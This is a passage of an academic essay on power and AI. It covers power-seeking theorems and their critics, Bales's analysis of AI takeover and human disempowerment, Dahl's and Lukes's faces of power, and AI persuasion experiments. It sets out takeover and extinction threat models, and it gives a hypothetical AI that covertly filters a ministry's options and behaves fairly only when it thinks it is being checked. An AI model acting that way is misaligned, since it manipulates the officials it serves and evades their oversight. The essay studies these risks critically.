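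| | B values the options exactly as A does | B's values are unrelated to A's | B's values are the reverse of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| B takes one option, A picks from the rest | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| B picks one outcome for both | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

When agents compete for separate options, agent A loses most to a rival with the same tastes, who takes A's favourite. A rival with opposite tastes does A no harm, because it takes the option A wanted least. When the agents must share one outcome, A loses most to a rival with opposite tastes and least to one with the same tastes.

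Strange goals therefore do not by themselves make an AI a rival. But some resources, such as energy and land, are useful for almost any goal, so an AI with very strange final goals may still want the same resources as humans. It could then be a bad neighbour in both rows, competing with humans for these resources and using them to build a world humans do not want.

Multi-agent work on Turner's measure agrees with the second row. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that power is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. It also describes a partial result that power is not scarce in this way when the players' payoffs are identical. In experiments with simulated agents, the researcher Edouard Harris found that agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete by default. Harris considers the human-AI version of this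 set-up a useful model of the limiting case but not of the transition to it.

### What the theorems do not show

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
3. They will pursue it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

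The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Turner's theorems mainly support the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with a lot of power in Turner's sense is in a good position to get what it wants, but it may want something benign, such as saving the whales.

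Thorstad also challenges the step of counting goals by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most goals favour entering it. If real AI systems would behave this way, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for their resistance to shutdown. If they would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what they would do.

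Counting the possible goals also does not show how likely training is to produce each of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could in theory have had one of many value systems that favour robbing or blackmailing her, but that does not mean she was lucky to be helped.

These objections seem sound, and Turner has been even harsher. In a note added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post presenting the theory, Turner called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner's reason was that its account of what rewards do in training is unrealistic.

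Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, arguing that power is useful for most goals but that this often predicts little about what an agent will do. If one choice leads to outcomes *a* or *b* and another to *c* or *d*, we can't predict which one a power-seeker would make unless we know its goals. The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome will do well whatever its goals are. The dominance arguments describe this situation, but Tarsney's result supports them only if such power is within reach, which needs a separate argument.

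### Bales's argument: who loses?

Even if AI systems do seek power and get it, it remains to be shown that humans would lose any. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines a simple argument that they would:

1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore other parties, probably including humans, will lose power.

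The first premise is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but it is false of power to act. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, and the patients can do more as well.

The second premise rests on the idea that things like money and technology are useful for almost any goal. That is a reason to expect AI systems to gain the power to act. But if "power" means the power to act throughout the argument, the first premise is false, and if it means domination throughout, nobody has yet given a reason to believe the second. The argument seems to work only because "power" means domination in the first premise and the power to act in the second.

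"Disempowerment" is ambiguous too, and Bales distinguishes three kinds:

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over humans.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form social ties.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Any of these can occur without the others. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth to humans, people might live well and take no orders but have no say in most of what civilisation became. An AI that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would incapacitate people without giving them any orders.

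Bales offers two ways to repair the argument. One is to show that AI systems would seek power over humans as a means to their other goals. The other is to show that AI systems could disempower humans just by gaining or using power to act.

### The first repair: AI that needs to control people

An AI might want power over humans to use their labour, or to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. These reasons apply only within a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". An AI below this range cannot control humans, while one above it has little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their resistance.

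If capabilities grow gradually, some systems will probably pass through the zone where they can control humanity but still need it. But this zone may not exist, if any AI strong enough to control humanity can also do without it. An AI in the zone might also later stop needing humanity, in which case domination could be temporary.

Even an AI within the zone might prefer trade to force. Countries often buy what others produce rather than conquer them, because wars are expensive and the attacker may lose. Humans who were attacked would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and other AI systems might side with them. Bales adds that trade may make conflict less likely by giving both sides something to lose.

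Trade and AI allies are hard to combine as sources of safety. Humans can find AI allies only if there are several independent AI systems. But Bales cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make it more likely because each country then depends less on any one partner. Trade might therefore do most to keep the peace when there is only one advanced AI, but humans would then have no AI allies.

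If humans are dangerous enough to give an AI a reason to control them, trying to subdue them by force may be too risky. But peaceful trade does not guarantee that humans keep their power, because the stronger party can set the terms. Critics have made this argument about the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road Initiative.

How much humans would lose also depends on the AI's goal. Bales contrasts a system that aims to advise on one stock trade within the next minute with one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method. The first has little reason to take control of civilisation, while the second might treat even minor interference as a threat and drive people to work as hard as possible.

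### The second repair: AI that takes what people need

The second repair does not require AI systems to control anyone. An AI that acquires land, energy or factories may leave less for humans, whether it steals them or buys up a limited supply. Using the power to act can also change the world other people live in. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that whoever plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations will have to live with.

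This route does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. An AI could be so far ahead of humans that it neither needs them nor faces any threat from them, and still use up the resources they need to survive. Bales considers incapacitation most likely if an AI has goals so broad that it always seeks more resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the extreme version of this argument in 2008, when he wrote that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

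Not every goal is like this. In the toy case above, ten reachable end states give an expected best value of 10/11, or about 0.91, and a hundred raise it only to 0.99. An agent with goals of that kind would soon have little reason to seek more options, but an agent that wants as much money as possible would still have good reason to. So a general claim that power is useful does not support the second repair. Supporting it requires showing that at least one powerful AI will have a goal that is very hard to satisfy, and that its makers will fail to restrain it.

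Bales concludes that the case for expecting humans to be disempowered is relatively strong if such assumptions hold, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. The second repair looks more promising because it depends on neither a middle range of capability nor any advantage of force over trade.

### Three more notions, and three more

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) finds a similar ambiguity but divides power differently. *Resource control power* is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. The president of the United States has a lot of it. *Goal robust power* is being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if things go wrong. Of two people taking a bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of this power, because that person can still get there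 if the bus breaks down. *Goal agnostic power* is being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who does not know which goal the agent has.

Carlsmith and Turner define something close to goal agnostic power. This concept is useful for forecasting, but an AI has no reason to care about goals it does not have. It will want goal robust power, which depends on its actual goal. Humans should fear resource control power most, and this can differ from the power an AI wants. For example, most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would refuse the presidency because it would get in the way of what they want to do.

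Levinstein and Rushing also imagine an AI that wants to calculate π. It might seize the world's chip factories, or it might decide that a thriving economy is a more reliable source of chips. It might also fill the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to do the calculation. They conclude that nobody should be confident about whether an advanced AI would seek dangerous control over resources. They estimate a 25% probability that one would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

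Some AI safety researchers instead distinguish dominance, bargaining power and the ability to get what one wants. Three historical examples show that someone can have much more of one than of another. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to the Chinese emperor Zhu Di, who ruled from 1402 to 1424, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than those they had brought. The founders of Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, so they had money to bargain with but commanded few people. In 1774 the English farmer Benjamin Jesty protected his family from smallpox by deliberately infecting them with cowpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the same year, despite his authority and wealth.

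Dominance is power over others, while Jesty had the power to act. Bargaining power has elements of both. Someone who pays people to do what they would not otherwise do has power over them by Dahl's definition, but those people may be glad to do it.

One view is that highly capable AI systems would have little use for dominance, which evolved among animals to avoid harmful fights. But law, taxation and defence all rest on the ability to make people comply, and it is not obvious that more intelligent agents could do without them. For example, an AI that relied on contracts with humans would still need someone to enforce the contracts.

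### The extinction test

These notions give very different answers about an AI that kills everyone.

| Kind of power | Would the AI need it? |
|---|---|
| Power over, in the sense of obedience | No. The victims do not have to do anything. |
| Bargaining power | Not necessarily, though it might help the AI buy materials or hire people who do not know its purpose. |
| Resource control power | Perhaps very little. An engineered disease could spread without its maker controlling food, energy or money. |
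| Goal agnostic power | No. An ability to kill people is useless for most goals. |
| Power to | Yes, but possibly only the power to do one thing. |

An AI could therefore cause human extinction without ruling anyone or even intending the extinction. Levinstein and Rushing compare this with the way people kill animals as a side effect of developing land.

Patel's argument that rulers depend on other people's cooperation is therefore a good objection to the prediction that an AI will govern the world, but a poor one to the prediction that an AI will destroy humanity. To keep running after destroying humanity, an AI would also need machines to generate its electricity and repair its hardware. This would require a great deal of power to act, but it still wouldn't require people to obey the AI.

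Extinction also shows that the three kinds of disempowerment describe what happens to the victims, while the notions in the table describe what the AI has. People who are killed are completely incapacitated. They are almost certainly also disenfranchised, although Bales notes the odd exception of an AI that carries out a plan humans left behind. Whether the AI dominated them depends on whether it held unchecked power over them before they died.

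### A benevolent master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party can dominate another without doing anything. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI in *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master*. He argues that if AI systems could overrule humanity whenever they chose, humans would depend on their goodwill, and making the systems kind would not change that.

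This standard is demanding, and it faces several objections. Some people deny that unused power disempowers anyone. If an AI never obstructs a person, that person can still do everything he or she could do before, and so has lost no power to act. Allen mentions a view on which power over people is not domination if it benefits them. Bales replies that power exercised for reasons other than benefiting people can still be domination even if it happens to benefit them, although the benefit may outweigh the harm.

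Bales also suggests that AI systems could create institutions to limit their own power over humans. That might not satisfy Pettit, because humans would still depend on the goodwill of AI if only other AI systems could enforce the limits.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an objective function that would make AI agents increase people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals, avoid great inequality in that ability, and manage the balance of power between humans and AI. This could protect people from incapacitation. But an agent that manages the balance of power has a good deal of power over those whose power it manages, so Sparrow's objection would still apply unless people could overrule the agent.

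Carlsmith assumes only that humans should not have power taken from them by AI systems they no longer control. This allows for a voluntary transfer of power. But people who give up power by choice can still be dominated afterwards if they have no way to take it back.

### Power over people by the AI systems of today

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) applies these questions to systems people already use. Lazar understands "power over" more broadly than Dahl does, as the ability to affect someone significantly by changing their prospects, their options, or their beliefs and desires. On this account, breaking someone's arm is an exercise of power even if it does not change what the person does. Killing everyone would count too, so the answer in the first row of the table depends on using Dahl's narrower sense.

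Lazar measures power over people by its degree, its scope and its concentration (how many people one party has power over). A small degree of power can matter a lot if it is concentrated. A system that changes each voter's chance of choosing a candidate by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any individual, but it could decide a close election. Automation can increase the degree of power without increasing the penalty. A bank that can remotely disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment has more power over the borrower than one that must send debt collectors, because the penalty is almost certain.

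The power often belongs to the people who run the AI system, but Lazar holds that an AI very likely has power itself if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. Lazar considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of AI exercising power over its users. The third condition makes this debatable, because a developer cannot supervise millions of conversations as they happen but can retrain the model or withdraw it. Whether that amounts to effective control probably depends on how quickly the developer would notice a problem.

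Lazar argues that power over people is open to objection even when AI is used for good ends, because it threatens their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves. Good results can outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them. Fully answering them also requires that the people who hold the power have the authority to use it, and that they use it in the right way, by giving reasons for their decisions and allowing others to challenge them.

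During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps on their phones would work. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing done by health authorities. Lazar argues that even if the companies struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

A critic could answer that outcomes matter more than procedure when lives are at stake, and that the companies may have been more careful with the data than some governments would have been. Lazar can accept this as a reason to let the companies' decision stand in an emergency, but it does not give them the authority to make the next decision.

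## Winning decisions and controlling the agenda

Dahl defined what it means for A to have power over B, but his definition doesn't include a way to find out who has power in a real place. In the late 1950s he tried to find out who had power in New Haven, Connecticut. The first two of political science's three "faces" of power came from the dispute that followed. The first is winning open decisions, and the second is keeping matters from coming up for decision.

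### Who won in New Haven

Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) starts from a puzzle about democracy in New Haven, where nearly every adult could vote but other political resources were distributed very unequally. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, less than a sixteenth of one per cent of taxpayers, held nearly a third of the city's real property by value. Studies of Muncie and Atlanta had concluded that a business elite ran those cities from behind the scenes, and Dahl wanted to know whether one ran New Haven.

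Dahl traced decisions in urban redevelopment, public education and the parties' nominations for office. He counted people as having direct influence if they successfully proposed or vetoed a policy. This was only one of six measures of influence in the book, as Baldwin points out, but it is the one critics attacked.

By this measure, only a few people had much direct influence, and they were not the same people in each area. Most citizens had only indirect influence, through elected leaders' concern about how voters would react. Dahl attributed this to what he called dispersed inequalities, meaning that by his time a person who was rich in one resource was usually not rich in the others. Before 1840, a small group of patrician families had the city's wealth, education, social standing and public offices. Industrialists then took over the wealth, and later politicians from immigrant families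 won office because voters liked them.

The sociologist G. William Domhoff re-examined the archives and Dahl's own interviews, and disagrees with him. Dahl had compared 231 families who attended the local debutante ball with 238 business leaders, and found only 24 people in both groups. *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* instead defines the upper class by membership in three social clubs. By that definition, 24 of the 25 directors of the city's largest bank were upper class. This shows that business leaders could easily have acted together, but not that they got their way. A stronger challenge to Dahl comes from one of the interviews, in which a member of the mayor's redevelopment team told Dahl's assistant that nothing happened in the town without the bank's support. That is one person's opinion, but if it was right, the bank had a veto that it rarely needed to use, and counting successful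 vetoes would have missed it.

### Matters that never come up

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had criticised Dahl's scoring on similar grounds in their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power". They argued that A also exercises power by confining public debate to issues that are harmless to A. A researcher who counts only wins and losses misses the proposals that people were too discouraged to make.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) describe how a community's dominant values, accepted procedures, existing power relations and instruments of force can all stop a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. They call these obstacles the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. A non-decision differs from a decision to do nothing, which is made only after the matter has come up. In one of their examples,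 school administrators in a small town had serious grievances. The town had a tradition of deciding everything unanimously, its leaders were mostly not professionals, and its values were those of farmers. The administrators kept their grievances to themselves, so nobody had to decide whether to reject them.

New Haven may have had a filter of this kind. Stone (2009) notes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Dahl thought all the major groups in the city shared a prevailing system of beliefs, which left only narrow and shifting issues to fight over. If so, Dahl's scores show who won on the issues that remained after this consensus had removed the larger ones.

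Geoffrey Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control from a general mobilization of bias. The objection is fair, because covert control requires someone to exercise it, while a town's customs may discourage complaints without anyone having planned it. *Power and the policy process* (2023), a textbook chapter on health policy, gives a clear case of covert control. In 1999 a committee of experts found from the tobacco industry's documents that the industry had secretly paid supposedly independent experts and journalists to keep the World Health Organization's attention on communicable diseases, and had staged events to distract from the harm done by smoking.

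### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

The best-known attempt to study non-decisions is Matthew Crenson's, which *Power and the policy process* summarises. Crenson wanted to know why air pollution was not a political issue in many American cities in the 1960s. He compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with equally dirty air and similar populations. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did nothing until 1962.

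Gary had a single dominant employer, U.S. Steel, and a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its pollution law. Crenson inferred that activists and city leaders in Gary expected U.S. Steel to react badly and so never put pollution on the agenda, without the company having to do anything. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. He concluded that such a reputation can restrict what a city decides even if industry never uses its power, and called the result "politically enforced neglect".

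The comparison of the two cities is weaker than it first appears because they differed in both their employers and their political parties, and either difference could explain Gary's delay. The interviews strengthen the case by showing a pattern across many cities, but that pattern could also have other causes.

Baldwin criticises the political theorist Steven Lukes for discussing the Gary case as if there were no trade-off between clean air and jobs. Gary's steelworkers may have disliked the smoke and still thought that a pollution law was not worth the risk to their jobs. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone had deceived them about their interests, but a much weaker reason to doubt that U.S. Steel had power over them. If people stay silent because they fear what a company will do to their jobs, the company's expected reaction has changed their behaviour, which is enough for power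 under Dahl's revised definition.

### Can anyone observe a non-decision?

The political scientists Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger objected that non-decisions are not a proper subject for research. Countless things fail to happen in any city, so a researcher has to pick a few as significant, and may pick the ones they think should have happened.

Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that nobody can see a non-decision, but hold that a researcher can see the grievance and the obstacles in its way. Working out why people kept quiet requires inferring their motives, but courts infer intentions from behaviour all the time. Bachrach and Baratz concede that their approach is harder to apply than Dahl's.

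Another reply is that Crenson used East Chicago's 1949 law as evidence of what a city like Gary might have done, so he did not have to rely on his own opinion of what should have happened. Together, the two replies seem good enough where somebody has a grievance and a suitable comparison exists. They do not help where people have no grievance because someone has shaped what they want. Lukes added this form of power in 1974 as the third face.

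Baldwin thinks the whole dispute was about how to detect power, not what it is. Bachrach and Baratz never cited Dahl's 1957 article, whose concept of power already covers control of the agenda. This seems right, since "not raising the matter" can be the response *x* in Dahl's formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city council ignores air pollution in a given year with probability 0.95 if a dominant company would object, and 0.6 if there is no such company. The company's power over the council on this matter is then 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, even if it never contacts a councillor. It is also a little unfair for textbooks to present Dahl as the scholar with a "one-dimensional" view of power, since he once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence.

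### Takeover as an open contest

Most stories of AI takeover involve the first face of power. An AI, or the people who control it, wants something that everyone else opposes, and the AI's side wins. Dahl's method would suit such a contest well. An observer could list the disputed decisions, such as whether to shut the system down, who gets the next supply of chips and whose orders the army follows, and record who proposed, who vetoed and who prevailed. The record would show whether the same party won on every issue, a pattern Dahl looked for in New Haven and did not find.

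Dahl's explanation of the New Haven result also raises the question of whether an advantage in AI would bring other advantages with it. An AI that knows far more than anyone else may still lack legal authority, money, votes and public trust. As long as different parties hold these resources, its advantage is one inequality among several. The dominance arguments depend on inequalities becoming cumulative again, as they were under the patricians, so that the party with the best AI also acquires the other resources. New Haven's history shows that one resource can, to some extent, bring others. The immigrant politicians began with little except popularity, which won them office, and office gave them legal powers and city jobs to hand out. But the industrialists' wealth did not keep these politicians from taking over the city's elected offices.

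The losing side in an open contest can also see that it is losing and respond. Governments that see an AI winning one dispute after another can pool their resources against it, cut off its electricity or at least stop taking its advice. A party that wants to avoid this would do better to influence which disputes arise.

### Officials who keep every decision

A hypothetical transport ministry wants to reduce road deaths. Its officials make every formal decision and can reject anything they are given. Three of them choose by majority vote between rebuilding junctions, installing speed cameras and training drivers. An AI system reads letters from the public, ranks the research and drafts the options paper, which includes the order in which the officials vote on the options.

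| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Junctions | Cameras | Training |
| Official 2 | Cameras | Training | Junctions |
| Official 3 | Training | Junctions | Cameras |

Junctions beat cameras, cameras beat training, and training beats junctions, each by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the paper asks the officials to choose between two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. For example, junctions beat cameras in the first vote and then lose to training. The system can therefore make any of the three options win by choosing the order of the votes, even though it hides nothing and each official votes for whichever option he or she prefers.

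This trick works only if the officials' preferences form a circle and none of the officials anticipates it. An official who looks ahead can vote differently in the first round or ask for another order. If one option would beat each of the others one-on-one, it wins in any order, so the system can stop it only by keeping it from reaching the officials.

Suppose lower speed limits are such an option. Many residents have written to ask for them, but the system has filed their letters under "other". It has ranked the best study in favour fortieth, and its paper lists only junctions, cameras and training. The officials debate these three options seriously and choose one. If Dahl's researchers had scored the decision by who successfully initiated or vetoed a proposal, they would have counted the officials as the winners and left the AI out of the results. The change in probabilities does capture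 the AI's influence: if the ministry would have passed over lower limits with probability 0.4 after seeing the whole file, and does so with probability 0.98 after seeing the filtered one, the filter's effect on this matter is 0.58.

Systems that sort and rank in this way already have many uses, such as determining which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen and which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025, *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*). Tumin and Edelmann argue that AI brings a fourth face of power, pre-emptive power, which arises when a system can act on its forecasts, alone or with people, before anyone makes a visible decision. Much of this looks like the second face working faster. But the system may also act on a matter itself, which does seem new, and then there is no later meeting at which an official could ask what was missing.

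Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how much such systems change decisions. A ministry could measure this by asking several teams of officials to decide the same case. Some teams would get the AI's options paper, some a paper by experienced colleagues, and some the full file with plenty of time to read it. The second group is essential because civil servants have always drafted options for ministers and left some out. If the two papers moved decisions equally far from those made with the full file, the ministry would have replaced one filter with another of similar strength. The replacement could still matter a great deal if many ministries used the same AI, because they would all miss the same options.

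### Whose power would it be?

An effect of 0.58 shows that the filter matters, but not who has the power. Tumin and Edelmann recommend asking who or what set the system's objectives, and who chose its data, set its alert thresholds and designed the means of overriding it. "Or what" allows for an answer that is not a person. By contrast, Bahrami's *AIgemony* (2025) holds that AI is not an agent in itself, although it has an "agential quality" that comes partly from how people use it and partly from the relative autonomy of its algorithms. Bahrami focuses mainly on influential people who use AI to spread narratives that suit them, which is a sensible starting point for the narrow systems Bahrami discusses. But if AI cannot be an agent by definition, no observation could show that it held the power, so it is better to specify what such an observation would look like.

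An investigator would have an easier task than Crenson in one respect. Crenson could not rerun Gary's history without U.S. Steel, but a ministry that keeps its records can feed the same letters and studies to the system a hundred times, changing one thing each time.

| Whose power? | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|
| The developer's | The developer chose a setting or a training method in order to play down such options. Lower limits return when the developer reverses it, whatever the ministry's instructions say. |
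| The user's | Someone in the ministry wrote instructions that exclude the option. It returns when the instructions change. |
| The officials' own | The system leaves out what it expects the officials to reject. The option returns when the system learns that they are open to it. |
| The AI's | Nobody asked for the omission or knew of it. When the investigator closes one route, the system keeps the option out by another, and nobody is in a position to correct it promptly. |
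| Nobody's | The omission comes from an accident, such as a lack of research on speed limits in the training data. It serves no consistent aim and disappears when someone fills the gap. |

The third row is easy to overlook. An AI that has learned to please its users may only be guessing what they want, like the senator in Dahl's chameleon problem. It may leave out the option of lower speed limits because the minister is known to hate them. The minister is then in the position of U.S. Steel in Gary, and the AI is in the position of the cautious city leaders.

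The fourth row requires the most evidence. Suppose the investigator asks for ten options instead of three, and the system now includes lower limits but greatly exaggerates their cost. This would be some evidence of an aim, but not enough, because a single bias in the training data could produce both the omission and the exaggeration. The evidence would be stronger if the system treated the option fairly whenever it had reason to think someone was checking, and unfairly otherwise, since an accidental bias would be unlikely to vary in this way. Even then, the developer might share the power if it knew about the behaviour and did nothing about it.

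The table does not cover power that benefits someone without anyone intending it, which belongs under structural power. It also presents the parties as competing for a single share of power, although a developer, a ministry and an AI could each have made the omission more likely.

Bachrach and Baratz would not have called most of this power. In their 1963 article, power requires a threat of serious loss, and an AI that drafts options papers does not usually threaten anyone. On their account, the system has *authority* if officials accept its paper because they believe that good reasons could be given for it, and "false" authority if no such reasons exist. Keeping something from officials without their realising it is *manipulation*, which Bachrach and Baratz class as a kind of force. On Dahl's broader definition, all of these can be power over the officials, but they call for different remedies.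 Officials can expose false authority by asking the system to justify its ranking, but they cannot ask why it left out an option they have never heard of, so they also need a list from someone who did not use the system.

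## Shaping what people want

Steven Lukes described a third face of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). On his account, A has power over B if A shapes B's beliefs and desires so that B accepts, or even welcomes, something against B's real interests. B then has no grievance, so no conflict appears. Leaving lower speed limits off the options paper, for example, works only until the officials hear of them from someone else, but nobody would need to hide the idea if the officials had already come to dislike it. Lukes drew partly on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who had asked how ruling groups win consent.

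Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant, which they use all day for years. The assistant never attacks trade unions, but it always treats pay as a private matter between each employee and the manager. Eventually nobody at the company wants a union. Dahl would find no decision to score, and Bachrach and Baratz would find no suppressed grievance.

Whether the company has exercised power depends on what the staff would have wanted if they had been free of its influence. Lukes argued in 1974 that people's real interests are what they would choose under relative autonomy, and above all independently of A's power. A researcher therefore has to find a place or time in which A has less power over them. Lukes noted that many Untouchables in India converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism when they had the chance, which he took as a sign that they had not freely accepted their place in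 the caste system. At the company, a researcher could give half the offices a different assistant and compare the staff's views a few years later.

### Who decides what people really want?

A researcher who tells contented people that they are mistaken about their own interests may only be expressing different values. A socialist and a libertarian could study the same company and disagree about whether it had any victims. Lukes tried to avoid this by leaving the choice to B, under conditions of autonomy. But nobody is free of influence. Without the company's assistant, the staff would still listen to their families, newspapers and union organisers, and someone would have to judge which of these influences leave people autonomous. The test works better for the narrower question of whether a particular A changed particular wants. Even that would be hard to answer if nearly everyone used the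 same few AI assistants, because there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

Some uses of the idea also make it impossible to refute. Bahrami quotes Lukes's remark that power is "at its most effective when least observable", and argues that people subject to AI-mediated governance are often unaware of their oppression even as they supply the system with data. If even contentment counts as evidence of domination, no evidence could count against the claim that people are dominated. Bahrami's claim would be easier to assess if it included a prediction, for example that people who learned how a system used their data would start to object.

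The anthropologist James C. Scott doubted that the contentment is usually real. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s and described it in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). Poor villagers deferred to rich landowners in public but mocked them in private. They also pilfered, worked slowly and sabotaged harvesting machines. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), Scott called what subordinates say among themselves the "hidden transcript". People who seem to consent may know their interests well but fear the consequences of speaking up. The landowners would still have power over them, but through anticipated reactions rather than control of their desires. By the same reasoning, the Untouchables who converted may never have accepted caste. And if the company can read what its staff type to the assistant, their polite remarks about pay are weak evidence that they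 are content with it.

Lukes replied in a second edition in 2005 that hidden resistance in some places does not show that consent is feigned everywhere, and that people can resent part of an order while accepting the rest. He also conceded several faults in the original definition:

- It covered only the exercise of power, not the capacity.
- It made all power over others harmful, although teachers and parents often use theirs for the good of those they control. What Lukes had defined was domination, which is only one kind of power.
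- It gave each party a single set of interests. A steelworker in Gary had an interest in clean air and another in keeping a job.

Lukes also gave up on finding a single correct account of real interests, and accepted that the answer depends partly on the purposes and framework of whoever is asking. He kept his central claim that domination can work through what people believe and want. He uses "domination" more narrowly than Pettit, who counts even a kind master as dominating.

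### Informing, persuading, manipulating and forming preferences

People often use "influence" for four different things, which the company's assistant can illustrate.

| | What the assistant does | Is it power on Lukes's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Gives accurate and balanced figures on union fees and pay | Usually not, since it helps staff to see their interests |
| Persuading | Argues openly against joining, with reasons the staff can check | Lukes was torn |
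| Manipulating | Invents figures, or leaves out the ones that favour a union | Yes, if staff then act against their interests |
| Forming preferences | Teaches staff over years to find the very idea of a union distasteful | Yes, if this goes against their interests; a good teacher also forms preferences, but does not dominate |

Lukes was torn about whether honest persuasion is power. A does change B's mind, but B accepts A's reasons freely, so one could equally say that the reasons changed it. Dahl's definition is simpler to apply. Under it, all four are power over the staff if they change what the staff do.

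In practice, these four are hard to tell apart by their effects. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI discussed a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. An AI told only to supply relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points out of 100, about as much as an AI told to persuade. The effect was clearly weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

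People also struggle to notice when persuasion becomes manipulation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that human and AI persuaders made. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied, and listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

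### How far AI moves people in experiments

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot for about ten minutes, and then rate their agreement again. A comparison group has no persuasive conversation. The difference between the groups estimates the effect of the persuasion, much like Dahl's subtraction.

The largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and covered 707 British political issues. Hause Lin and colleagues published a study of real elections in *Nature* at the same time. Three papers from 2026 used harder tests. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with a campaign video, and *Artificial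 intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked people to sign real petitions. The study of expert persuaders compared AI with champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

| Experiment | People and models | Compared with | Shift straight afterwards | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British issues | 76,977 people; 19 models | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month, for one model |
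| Lin and colleagues, elections | 2,306 Americans, 1,530 Canadians, 2,118 Poles; 12 models | People whose chatbot backed the rival candidate | 2–3 points in the US; about 10 among opponents in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | 12,988 people; 4 models | An unrelated video or blank page; a campaign video | Support for an immigration policy up 20 points, against 13.5 for the campaign video | Measured only straight afterwards |
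| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 people; models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 | A neutral conversation with AI | 12.8 and 19.7 points more likely to sign, in two studies | Measured only straight afterwards |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, experts | 6,923 people; 6 models | A neutral conversation with AI; human persuaders | 12.9 points for AI, 7.3 for humans | 1.9 and 0.4 points after 5–10 months |

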